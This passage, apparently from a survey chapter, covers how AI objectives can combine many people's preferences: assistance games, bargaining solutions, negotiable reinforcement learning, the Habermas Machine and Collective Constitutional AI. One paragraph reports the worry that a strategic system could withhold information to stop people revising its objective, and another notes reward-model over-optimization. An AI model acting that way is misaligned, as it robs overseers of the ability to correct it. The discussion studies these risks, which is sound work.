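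A system can remain uncertain and ask when it needs to, instead of trying to ask everything in advance. *Assistance games*, which Hadfield-Menell and others introduced in 2016, formalize this idea. A person and a system work together to maximize the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The system has to infer it from what the person says and does, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

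Suppose the system assigns a 75% probability to the second person's utility for X being 0.6 and a 25% probability to its being 0.2. Her expected utility is then 0.5, so X has an expected total of 1.1, compared with 1.0 for Y, and the system would choose X if it did not ask her. If it asks first and she answers truthfully, it can choose X if X's total is 1.2 and Y if X's total is 0.8, which gives an expected total of $0.75 \times 1.2 + 0.25 \times 1.0 = 1.15$. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces total utility by less than 0.05. Zhou and colleagues likewise treat asking for clarification as one of the actions a system chooses among, along with refusing, admitting uncertainty and referring a question to a person.

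The calculation works because the system already treated 0.2 as a possibility. If it had been certain of 0.6, it would not have asked. Spizzirri adds that assistance games allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether she has one, so they can't represent someone whose values leave P and H unranked. The system also has to ask the right person, and an assistant that checks only with its user will not learn that a neighbour objects to the answer. Once several people have answered, some rule still has to combine their answers, and here the developer chose the sum.

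### Revising the objective

Developers can change an objective over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a version of their model in which the person can replace the robot's objective at regular intervals. She names the attributes whose further increase would currently matter most to her, lets the robot improve them for a while, and then reconsiders. In the three-goods example, she would name the first two goods while they were scarce and stop the robot at the even split. Under suitable conditions, each round is an improvement, and if the robot also leaves unnamed attributes unchanged, the process can converge to the best possible state.

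The conditions are demanding. The person has to observe everything she cares about, including attributes missing from the current objective, and the robot must change the world slowly enough for her to react. The robot must also not waste resources. Otherwise, it could destroy a large amount of something the objective omits for a tiny gain in something it includes, and the person's only strategy with a guaranteed result would be to switch it off immediately.

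According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round brings a smaller improvement. Spizzirri argues that such updates merely replace one fixed target with a newer one. That is true, but how much it matters depends on how far the system can go wrong before the next update. A later update can easily fix an assistant that hedges too much, but it can't undo irreversible harm.

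Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the possibility that a sufficiently strategic system could interfere with revisions to its objective. If it predicts that people will change the objective, it may withhold the information that would lead them to do so. An assistance game reduces this incentive by making the person's corrections useful to the system, as long as the system remains uncertain about what the person wants.

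Revision also requires someone to recognize a fault and have the authority to correct it. If the assistant has been giving plain verdicts for a year, most of the 60 will think it is working well, while the 40 may see each verdict as evidence that it needs changing.

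## Bargaining between stakeholders

If the assistant already gives plain verdicts (P), the 60 people who like them have no reason to vote for a change. They might still agree to one if the other 40 offered something in return. Unlike a vote, a bargain needs everyone's consent, so each party must end up at least as well off as it would be without an agreement. Economists call this requirement *individual rationality*.

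The result therefore depends on what happens if the parties don't agree, even when everyone's ranking stays the same. Suppose the assistant will refuse to answer (R) until all 100 people agree on something else. The 40 reject plain verdicts (P) because they prefer a refusal, but all 100 can agree on a hedge (H), which everyone prefers to a refusal. If the assistant will instead give plain verdicts until they agree on something else, the 60 reject every change and P stays.

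Bargaining also lets people trade one question for another. Suppose the two groups disagree about how the assistant should answer medical questions too, and that getting its way is worth this much to each group:

| | Death penalty | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 | 1 | 4 |
| The 40 | 4 | 1 |

Majority voting on each question gives the group of 60 a total of 5 and the group of 40 nothing. If each group concedes the question it cares less about, both get 4. But the group of 60 would accept this trade only if it couldn't insist on a vote, which gives it 5.

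### Nash's solution

A bargaining problem has two parts. The *feasible set* contains every combination of utilities that the parties could reach by agreeing, including by agreeing to a lottery. The *disagreement point* is what each party receives if they reach no agreement. The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that a rule for choosing among the feasible agreements should satisfy four axioms, which Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar (2026), in *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery*, use as a standard for AI negotiators:

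- *Pareto efficiency*: no other feasible agreement would make one party better off without making another worse off.
- *Symmetry*: if the problem looks the same when the parties swap places, they get the same utility.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utilities doesn't change which agreement the rule selects.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing agreements that the rule didn't select doesn't change its selection. (Arrow's condition of the same name is a different one.)

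Only one rule satisfies all four. With $F$ for the feasible set and $d_i$ for party $i$'s utility at the disagreement point, it selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains:

$$\max_{u \in F,\; u \ge d}\;\prod_i (u_i - d_i)$$

The condition $u \ge d$ enforces individual rationality. Without it, an agreement that harmed two people could score well, because two negative numbers have a positive product.

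Suppose two people divide one unit of utility and get nothing if they fail to agree, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). The problem is symmetric, so each gets 0.5. Now suppose the first person would get 0.4 without an agreement. By scale invariance, we can subtract 0.4 from all her utilities, which leaves two people in identical positions dividing the remaining 0.6. Each gains 0.3, so the first person gets 0.7 and the second gets 0.3. The product of their gains is 0.09, compared with 0.05 for an even split.

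Nash's solution is scale invariant, so unlike Harsanyi's weighted sum, it needs no common scale for different people's utilities. It does need each person's utility at the disagreement point.

### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky rejected Nash's fourth axiom in 1975. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain.

The two solutions agree in both examples above, but they differ if one party has a lower maximum. Suppose the disagreement point is (0, 0) again, but the second person can't get more than 0.5. Nash's solution still gives each person 0.5, because the limit removes only agreements that solution hadn't selected. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, the first person gets 2/3 and the second gets 1/3, so each gets two thirds of their maximum.

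A defender of Kalai and Smorodinsky can object that Nash's solution gives the second person everything she could have hoped for and the first person only half. A defender of Nash can reply that the first person has done nothing to deserve more. Both positions are reasonable, but if the first person demands 2/3 and the second demands 1/2, their demands exceed what there is to share, and they may end up with nothing. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022) lists different notions of fairness among the challenges for cooperation between AI systems.

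### Who sets the disagreement point

When two people with fallbacks $d_1$ and $d_2$ divide one unit under Nash's solution, the first gets $0.5 + (d_1 - d_2)/2$, as long as this doesn't exceed the whole unit. Only the difference between the fallbacks matters, so a useful skill and a threat can have the same effect. If both fallbacks start at zero, the first person can raise her share from 0.5 to 0.7 either with a skill that gives her a fallback of 0.4 or by credibly threatening to make the other person 0.4 worse off if they don't agree.

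If the parties can't agree on an AI system, the fallback might be no system, the system people already have, or a separate system for each party. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two nations that could share one powerful AI system. If they can't agree on how it should behave, each may build its own, and they may end up in an arms race that leaves both with less time for safety. A nation that expects to win the race has less to fear from a failure to agree, so it can demand more weight in the shared system's objective, which would then reflect the balance of power before the system existed.

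One can defend this result with Critch's argument that asking whose values a shared system ought to serve is pointless unless sharing is attractive enough for the parties to cooperate. If a designer treated the disagreement point as (0, 0) when the first person's real fallback was 0.4, the resulting even split would still be better for her than leaving. But if her fallback were 0.6, she would do better to leave, and the designer would need some way to compel her to stay.

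Companies that develop an AI product together have bargaining power over one another. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) models a firm that builds a general-purpose AI system and specialists that adapt it for particular uses. The firms bargain over revenue before they invest, and a specialist can obtain a share even when costs differ greatly, because it can walk away. If there is only one specialist, its departure keeps the product off the market. A person whose loan application the product will score has no comparable contribution to withhold.

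Nash's solution can also favour people who are better able to take risks. Suppose two people divide \$100. The first is rich, and her utility rises equally with each dollar. The second is poor, and his utility is the square root of what he receives, because the first few dollars matter most to him. If both get nothing without an agreement, Nash's solution gives the rich person about \$67 and the poor person about \$33. The poor person gets less because he would accept a small but certain share to avoid the risk of getting nothing.

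Training an AI negotiator on human bargains doesn't remove such inequalities because, according to Singh and colleagues, models learn the power asymmetries and biases in those bargains. They instead steer a model towards Nash's solution as it generates a proposal. In their tests, every proposal gave each party at least as much as its disagreement point. The method scored 99% on synthetic problems for how close its proposals came to the highest possible product of gains, but only 54% and 89% on two collections of human negotiations. The model receives the disagreement points as inputs, so even a perfect score would not correct any unfairness in them.

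### Parties with different beliefs

People who share a system may disagree about facts as well as values. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of Alice and Bob, whose robot will divide a cake. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

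Splitting the cake gives Alice and Bob 20 each. Suppose they instead tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects to get $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. Both prefer this bet, so always splitting the cake is not Pareto-optimal.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't carry out the bet. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1-r$, giving Alice the cake scores $30r$, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores $30(1-r)$. Alice gets the whole cake if $r$ is above 2/3, Bob gets it if $r$ is below 1/3, and they share it if $r$ is in between. The colour doesn't affect these scores, so it can't change the robot's choice unless two options tie. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two options do tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one person would still get at most half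 the cake.

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal policy must instead change the weights as it learns. It multiplies each party's starting weight $w_j$ by $P_j(o)$, the probability that this party assigned to what the system has since observed, and chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\sum_j w_j\,P_j(o)\;\mathbb{E}_j[U_j \mid o, a]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_j$ also uses party $j$'s own beliefs. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, the robot does this:

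| Colour | Alice's weight | Bob's weight | Alice's share of the total weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 90% | Alice gets the cake |
| Green | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 | 10% | Bob gets the cake |

The weights shift because Alice and Bob judge the plan before they see the cake. Alice cares mostly about what the robot will do with a red cake, since she expects one, and Bob cares mostly about what it will do with a green one. Each gives up something in the case they think is unlikely. If they had the same beliefs, $P_j(o)$ would be the same for both and their relative weights would never change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

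Priority can shift quickly. If Alice and Bob both treated the cakes' colours as independent, and the robot sees three red cakes in a row, Alice's weight becomes 729 times Bob's. A green cake after a single red one would make their weights equal again.

Critch calls this approach *negotiable reinforcement learning*, and he continued the work with Desai and Russell in 2018. He hopes parties will find a shared system more attractive if each expects to benefit from being right. But Alice and Bob can't both be right. If the true probability of a red cake is $q$, Alice gets $30q$ on average and Bob gets $30(1-q)$. Their total is 30 whatever $q$ is, compared with 40 if they split the cake. Each expects to get more from the bet than from splitting, even though the bet lowers their total. The same problem arose for the two people who wanted plain verdicts about the death penalty because each expected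 the verdicts to help their own side.

The rule also gives more influence over a system's goals to people who predicted events well, which is a questionable reason to count their values more. A company with good forecasters could gradually gain influence at the expense of the public. A party that has lost its bets may also no longer want to keep the agreement, and Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts work only if both sides stay willing to keep them. They also assume that each side already knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Bob learned that Alice had spoken to the baker, he would probably change his mind instead of betting against her.

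### Whether people favour sums or products

*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) tested whether people's idea of a good compromise is closer to a sum of utilities or a product. Participants imagined a health department choosing among three proposals that affected three equally large groups, for example by lowering the cost of a medical visit or shortening the wait for one. One proposal might save two groups \$101 per visit and the third only \$1, while another saved every group \$51. The first has the larger sum (203 compared with 153), but the second has a much larger product (132,651 compared with 10,201).

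In the main set of scenarios where the two rules disagreed, participants strongly favoured the product:

| | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 116 of 216 | 37 of 216 |
| With charts | 145 to 165 of 216 | 24 to 38 of 216 |

One version of the charts showed each proposal's sum as an area, another showed its product as a volume, and a third showed both. All three strengthened the preference for the product, so the result doesn't depend on showing the product as a volume. Participants also preferred the product to maximin, and to sums with a penalty for inequality whenever the two gave different results.

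Some participants probably found the numbers hard to follow. When both rules favoured the same proposal, 56 of 132 responses to the version without charts selected it, not far above the 44 expected from random guessing. With charts, between 85 and 100 did. The wording may also have influenced the result, since asking for the "best compromise" could encourage people to look for a proposal that gives every group something. They might answer differently if asked which proposal would do the most good.

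The experiment supports the Nash product as a way of sharing gains, but it didn't test how Nash's solution treats unequal disagreement points, because Moore and colleagues gave every group the same one. We don't know whether the participants, all adults in the United States, would have given more to a group because it would lose less if there were no agreement.

How much the choice of rule matters in practice depends on the data. Moore and colleagues compared the two rules on three existing datasets of value judgments. The rules disagreed in about 15% of cases in one dataset and in 1% or fewer in the other two.

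### Models that simulate a bargain

The people affected by a decision can rarely meet to negotiate it. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an AI system should estimate what those people would have agreed to. This is a form of *contractualism*, the family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people would agree to under fair conditions. Levine and colleagues call a system's simulation of the negotiation *virtual bargaining*.

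Simulation takes time and computing power, so the system should use it only when it is worth the cost. Often a simple rule will do. If $m$ is a method of deciding, $x_m$ the arrangement it leads to, $\Delta u_i$ person $i$'s gain over not cooperating, and $C$ the cost of using the method, the system should solve

$$\max_{m}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big]$$

Subtracting a cost from the product makes the choice depend on the units of people's utilities. If we multiply one person's utilities by ten, the product grows tenfold but the cost stays the same, so a slow and expensive method looks more worthwhile.

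Levine and colleagues tested the idea on four language models from 2025. In the stories they used to develop their prompts, a stranger offers a man called Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. The stranger offers less than \$20 for something like breaking all the windows in the easy cases, and more than \$1 million for something like sticking a few plastic forks in the lawn in the hard ones. A rule against damaging other people's property forbids both, but a neighbour who could negotiate would surely agree to the forks.

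The main test used 240 similar stories about AI agents. In one, an agent had to decide whether to open a protected file belonging to a research collaborator whom nobody could reach. Models that followed simple rules did well on the easy cases and badly on the hard ones. Models that simulated a bargain were nearly perfect on both but produced the most text. Models that could choose between the two methods fell in between, with fairly high accuracy and less text than models that always bargained. The smallest model, o4-mini, seemed to benefit most from having this choice.

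These results show that the models can apply a standard once it is explained to them, but not that they can predict what real people would agree to. The researchers decided the correct answers themselves, using mutual benefit as the criterion, and the virtual bargaining prompt told the model to look for mutual benefit and treat the outcome as the moral answer. The correct answer was to break the rule in every hard case and to follow it in every easy case. The stories also described the harms and benefits, so the models didn't have to find out what the absent collaborator cared about.

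### Defaults in a moral parliament

Bargaining methods can also help someone who is unsure which moral theory is right. She can imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to how plausible she finds it. The research organization Rethink Priorities built the Moral Parliament Tool, which uses this idea to divide money among charitable projects. Users can choose from several voting and bargaining methods, including Nash's.

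One advantage of bargaining, according to Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, is that it may not require comparing utilities across theories. Suppose one theory counts monkeys equally with people and another counts only people. It is hard to say whether destroying a forest is worse under the first theory than saving it is under the second. In a bargain, each theory can control its own share of the budget and make deals that are improvements by its own standards.

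The tool's builders found that the results depended heavily on the default, their term for the disagreement point. They first assumed that, without an agreement, each theory would spend its own share as it liked. Each theory usually had projects that suited it well, so moving money to a compromise made at least one theory worse off, and true bargains were rare. A neutral default worth zero to everyone produced more compromises, but many theories would have preferred to keep their share of the money.

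This is an informal report from one team, but a small example shows how it can happen. Suppose two worldviews bargain over options A and B. The first cares about suffering everywhere, and the second cares mostly about local matters. One possible default is the world's present course, and another is the worst possible outcome, which the first worldview regards as 10,000 units worse than the present course and the second as only 2 units worse:

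| Default | Gains from A | Gains from B | Product for A | Product for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present course | 2 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 20 | 24 |
| Worst outcome | 10,002 and 12 | 10,004 and 8 | 120,024 | 80,032 |

With the second default, the first worldview gains so much from any agreement that the difference between A and B hardly affects the product. The choice therefore follows the preference of the second worldview, which would lose much less if there were no agreement.

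The builders' experience came up in a discussion of *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* (John, 2025), which argues for giving everyone's values a say in what advanced AI does. Some participants thought the choice of default wouldn't matter much. Others accepted that an agreement among very many people might have to leave someone worse off than they would be under the default. Allowing this would make agreement easier to reach, but it would remove the guarantee that no one ends up worse off than the default, which distinguishes bargaining from voting.

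*Metanormative Methods* raises a related question about whether a parliament should let its members extort one another and, if not, how its rules could prevent it. Forbidding threats requires a way to tell them from ordinary refusals to cooperate. A delegate who says she will spend her share on something the others hate may be threatening them or stating her plans.

### What a bargain cannot protect

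The guarantee that nobody does worse than at the disagreement point holds only for the utilities the developer has recorded. In the earlier example of two people sharing an assistant, the form recorded setting X as worth 0.6 to each and Y as worth 0.5, but it omitted an objection that made X worth only 0.2 to the second person. If having no assistant is worth 0.3 to each, Nash's solution selects X, because its product of recorded gains is 0.09, compared with 0.04 for Y. The second person then gets 0.2 instead of the 0.3 she would have had without an agreement, an outcome she could have refused if she had negotiated in person.

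A simulated version of her would have the same weakness unless the developer knew about her objection. Whoever builds the simulation decides what she wants, how strongly she wants it and when she will give in. These decisions are another encoding of her values, which she may never see. The risk is greatest when a system uses simulated consent to justify breaking a rule that protects someone. The collaborator in the test might have protected the file for a reason the system didn't know.

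Bargaining doesn't protect people who are left out of it. Suppose two companies can choose between a plan that raises each company's utility by 0.5 and lowers a third person's by 1, and a plan that raises each company's utility by 0.45 and harms nobody. Nash's solution selects the first plan because the product of the companies' gains is 0.25, compared with about 0.20 for the second. If the third person took part and could keep what she has by refusing, she would veto the first plan. Future generations and animals can't take part. A developer could appoint someone to represent them, but they couldn't object if the representative misunderstood their interests or traded those interests away.

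### Bargaining over rules

A contractualist can reply that people don't need to bargain over every outcome, because they can agree on a rule and apply it to many cases. This requires less information. For example, the residents of a town can agree to ban loud noise after 10 pm without measuring how much each of them values sleep each night. Levine and colleagues treat rules as stored results of earlier bargains, and suggest that people could also agree in advance on how much weight to give one another's welfare.

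The 100 people could similarly agree on a rule for all contested political questions instead of bargaining over the death penalty alone. For example, the assistant could lay out the considerations first and give a verdict only if the user asks again. The 60 could still get a verdict by asking a second time, and the 40 might accept this because fewer people would receive one. If the rule is written down, people can also check whether the assistant follows it.

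Rules still need interpretation. In an example from Levine and colleagues, a town bans noise after 10 pm, but everyone affected by a New Year's Eve party has agreed to it. Enforcing the ban would then serve nobody, and a system that took the ban's purpose into account could make an exception. This is sensible if the neighbours really have agreed, but if the system only predicts that they would, the exception is only as reliable as its predictions about them. Levine and colleagues suggest that the system could simulate a new agreement or ask people again if circumstances or people's interests change.

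Bargaining over a rule also requires a disagreement point. If the assistant keeps giving plain verdicts until the 100 people adopt a rule, the 60 can hold out for one that changes very little. But negotiating a few rules is feasible for real people, unlike negotiating every answer an assistant gives. Levine and colleagues suggest saving this slower process for new situations that affect many people, and point to legislatures and citizens' assemblies as existing ways to do this.

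## Deliberation, and turning its results into training objectives

In a *deliberation*, people exchange reasons before they decide, so they may change their minds or think of an option nobody had listed. A vote or a bargain instead starts from the preferences people already have.

Suppose the 100 people discuss the death penalty question and someone proposes a new answer, V, the compromise from the last section: considerations first, and a verdict only if the user asks again. Most of the 60 who like a plain verdict (P) see V as a slightly tiresome version of it. But the 40 persuade 11 of them that one system shouldn't volunteer the same verdict to millions of people. The 40 themselves still prefer a hedge (H), but they like V better than a refusal (R):

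| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | P | V | H | R |
| 11 | V | P | H | R |
| 40 | H | V | R | P |

V beats P by 51 to 49, H by 60 to 40 and R by 100 to 0. No voting rule could have chosen V before the discussion, because V wasn't on the ballot.

Deliberation has changed objective functions used in practice. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe how the United States revised its rules for allocating kidneys, starting in the early 2000s. The old system considered patients' waiting time and how many extra years of life they could expect. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and whether it ignored medical urgency. The revision took 20 years and many rounds of public consultation. Doctors and patient groups widely praised the resulting algorithm, which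 weighed ten variables.

The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma behind such delays. A deliberation should include many people, give them equal influence and let them think carefully, but doing all three is hard. A national referendum includes everyone equally, but most voters never discuss the question with anyone who disagrees. A citizens' assembly gives its members time to think, but few people can take part.

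### The Habermas Machine

In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a system that uses language models to make deliberation faster. They named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people reach understanding through discussion. It works with groups of up to five people:

1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
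2. A language model writes many candidate statements, for example 32, that try to express the group's common ground.
3. A reward model reads each person's opinion and predicts how much she would agree with each candidate. The system turns these predictions into a ranking for each person.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and selects the best candidates.
5. The participants rank the selected statements themselves, and the winner becomes the group's draft.
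6. Each person writes a critique of the draft. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements, and the group ranks those.
7. Each person chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question.

The voting rule is the *Schulze method*, which handles cycles by comparing chains of majorities. In the cycle from the discussion of Arrow's theorem, P beat H with 60 votes, H beat R with 75 and R beat P with 65. A chain is as strong as its weakest majority, so the chain from H through R to P has a strength of 65. P beats H directly with only 60, so H ranks above P. H also ranks above R, so H wins. The Schulze method selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, so it would select V in the example above.

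An earlier version of the system predicted how strongly each person would agree and combined the predictions, using rules that ranged from taking the average to considering only the most dissatisfied person. Tessler and colleagues explain that this assumes strength of feeling can be compared between people, and that it may reward those who exaggerate. The researchers switched to rankings to avoid both problems, but rankings lose information about how much people care.

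The third step is an encoding and, like any other, it can misrepresent what people prefer. Suppose the reward model wrongly predicts that two of the 11 people who now prefer V prefer P, perhaps because they described at length what they used to like about P. P then wins the simulated election 51 to 49. Participants can correct this mistake with their own votes only if V is among the statements the system shows them.

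This step also matters more than the writing. By removing parts of the system, the researchers found that the simulated election contributed most to producing statements people endorsed. The reward model, trained on participants' rankings, predicted those rankings better than a much newer and larger general-purpose model. But Tessler and colleagues warn that such a model may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, which would fix errors in the encoding instead of relying on the voting rule to compensate for them.

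### What the experiments found

Tessler and colleagues studied 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They trained the system on data from 2,110 people on an online platform, where those over 65 were underrepresented, and later replicated their findings in a separate, demographically representative sample. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) calls the study's sample representative, which is true of the replication sample but not of the training group.

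According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026), just over 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those by people who played the role of mediator. That is a modest lead, although the machine needed seconds and the human mediators needed several minutes. The experiment can't show how the machine compares with a skilled facilitator who brings people together in a room, because the participants never spoke to one another. Not speaking made it easier for them to be frank but gave them less chance to build trust.

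Groups were less divided after the process. Sharoff reports that support grew more for majority positions than for minority ones. But the first drafts reflected minority opinions roughly in proportion to the minority's size, and the revised statements gave them more weight than that. A minority's views can therefore be overrepresented in the statement even as its members move towards the majority.

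Those members may have heard a good argument, or they may have given in when they saw they were outnumbered, and the final ratings would look the same either way. Tessler and colleagues report that biases in the statements had no statistical relationship with how people's beliefs changed. This is some evidence against manipulation by the machine, but it doesn't rule out ordinary social pressure.

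### Larger groups and absent participants

Tessler and colleagues propose extending the method to 1,000 people by forming 100 tables of ten and finding common ground at each one. The machine would then find common ground among the tables in each of ten clusters, and finally among the clusters. People could inspect the statement at every level, which would be easier than checking whether one text fairly summarizes 1,000 opinions.

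However, each level adds another round of aggregation. If each level simply followed the majority, a view could win with the support of six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is only 216 people out of 1,000. This would require a very uneven seating plan, and the Habermas Machine looks for agreement instead of just counting votes. Even so, the way people are divided into tables would need as much scrutiny as the voting rule.

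Even with an efficient mediator, people must read, write and come back. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested a public platform on which AI agents deliberate for absent users. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views and later uses the notes to write opinions and rank statements. The user can correct anything the agent submits. The Schulze method again picks the winning statement.

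The agents' opinions probably resembled one another more than their users' opinions did. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average textual similarity of 0.745 to others in the same deliberation, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview on the specific topic. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes began with the same phrase. Agents with longer notes about their users didn't write more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the language model's own tendencies were replacing information about the user, though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and similar wording doesn't prove that an opinion is wrong.

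The platform also has to count people who haven't responded to a new statement, so it places the statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent revises the ranking. This is a reasonable placeholder, but the Schulze method counts it like any other preference, even for a user who would have hated the statement.

### Whether consensus is the right target

A system that maximizes endorsement may learn to produce statements that nobody objects to. Tessler and colleagues found the machine's statements informative in small groups but worry that they could become short and bland in large ones. Low and colleagues found a related trade-off among ten ways of producing a joint statement, none of which was best at both representing the participants and giving a policymaker something definite to act on. Their finding is tentative because it rests on language models' judgments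 of only ten deliberations.

Other critics think consensus is the wrong goal even when the result isn't bland. Zaghouani summarizes an argument by Volpe (2025), who reads Habermas as treating a kind of consensus as a precondition of good discussion rather than its goal. On this view, pushing people towards an agreed text can undermine their freedom to work out what they think. Other critics in the same survey object that the text may hide real conflicts, or that nobody can tell whose opinion shaped which phrase.

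In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply a similar argument to issues such as abortion. They think people on each side may start from coherent but incompatible values, so there is often no principled middle ground. If someone moves from 7 to 4 on an opinion scale after talking to a chatbot, she may have reconsidered, or she may be tired or deferring to a chatbot that sounds confident, so a developer who treats the lower score as success is relying on a proxy for reconsideration. Their prototype, CONSIDER, argues against the user's position to help her understand what she values rather than to change her mind.

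This may be a better way to spend an hour discussing the death penalty. But it doesn't help a developer who needs a default answer, because the users may finish with clearer values and still disagree. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also acknowledge that the Habermas Machine considers minority critiques and doesn't aim for the midpoint between opinions. A common-ground statement can record that the group disagrees about the death penalty but agrees on how an assistant should discuss it.

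Zaghouani proposes to keep the search for a joint statement but change what it optimizes:

$$\alpha\,\text{Endorse} + \beta\,\text{Coverage} + \gamma\,\text{Diversity} - \delta\,\text{Erasure}$$

Coverage measures how well a statement reflects each cluster of opinions, diversity gives extra credit for including minority clusters, and erasure penalizes the omission of important critiques. Facilitators and representatives of the participants would agree on acceptable ranges for the weights beforehand. Agreeing on these ranges makes the trade-off visible, but the new measures are proxies too. They depend on how similar a clause is to what someone wrote, and a clause that dismisses an opinion may use much the same words as one that supports it.

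### Statements that represent different groups

*Generative social choice*, which Sara Fish and colleagues introduced in 2023, produces several statements instead of one. It uses a language model to write a short list that represents people's free-form opinions proportionally. Low and colleagues credit it with giving this kind of AI-mediated deliberation a theoretical foundation.

With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The method asks the language model for a statement that some 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. It assigns the statement to the 20 who rate it highest, sets them aside and repeats the process with the remaining 80. In formal terms, let $u_i(\alpha)$ be person $i$'s rating of statement $\alpha$, and $\omega_i$ the statement she ends up with. The guarantee is that there is no group $S$ of at least 20 people, no statement $\alpha$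 and no rating $\theta$ for which

$$u_i(\alpha) \ge \theta > u_i(\omega_i) \quad \text{for every } i \in S$$

So if every member of such a group rates her own statement below, say, 7 out of 10, no missing statement would get at least 7 from all of them.

To prove this, suppose such a group existed, and consider the moment when the method first assigned a statement to any of its members. All 20 members were still unassigned, so the language model could have written $\alpha$, which all 20 rate at $\theta$ or higher. The statement it wrote must have done at least as well, so everyone assigned to it rates it at $\theta$ or higher. That includes a member of the group, which contradicts the assumption that every member rates their assigned statement below $\theta$.

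The guarantee covers even statements nobody had thought of, which ordinary voting rules can't guarantee anything about. But it assumes that the language model finds the best possible statement and predicts everyone's ratings correctly, and that a rating of 7 means roughly the same to everyone. Even with a fair list, as with a proportional set of rankings, the developer still has to choose what the assistant does when a user asks about the death penalty.

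### From public votes to a trained model

Collective Constitutional AI collected public opinions and used them to train a model. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran the project in 2023. They recruited about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be broadly representative of the population, to help write principles for a chatbot. Saffron Huang, Divya Siddarth and colleagues described the project in a 2024 paper.

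Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The organizers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants added 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each, so most people voted on only a small share of the statements. Polis identified two groups whose members voted similarly.

The researchers selected statements using *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement. If 90% of each group agree with a statement, it scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. If everyone in one group agrees but only 60% of the other do, it scores 0.60. Like Nash's product, the measure favours statements that have support in both groups.

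It also filters out the questions on which the groups disagree, although a developer may need guidance on those. If the 60 and the 40 were the two groups and voted on the statement that an assistant should give a plain verdict, both the statement and its opposite would score close to zero. The constitution would then not mention the issue, but the model would still have to answer.

The researchers merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for comparing answers, in the form "Choose the response that...". The resulting constitution overlapped by about half with the one Anthropic had written. It put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers trained one model on each constitution.

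The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless. The model with the public constitution showed less bias on a benchmark covering nine social categories, such as age and disability. The two models reflected similar political opinions. The project showed that public input can shape a working model without making it less capable. However, a bias benchmark doesn't measure whether the participants would recognize their own values in that model.

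Merging the statements reduced their combined weight in training. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that constitutional training draws one principle each time a model compares two answers. Suppose a constitution has three principles, which ask the assistant to be direct, to be impartial and not to push its opinions on users. If the first favours P and the other two favour H, H wins two thirds of the comparisons. If an editor merges the last two principles, P and H each win half.

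Each principle now functions as a voter. If the system draws the principles equally often and fits a Bradley–Terry reward model to the results, the theorem about Borda scores applies to them as it does to people. An editor who removes duplicate principles is therefore also deciding how many votes each idea gets.

### Public input at OpenAI and Anthropic

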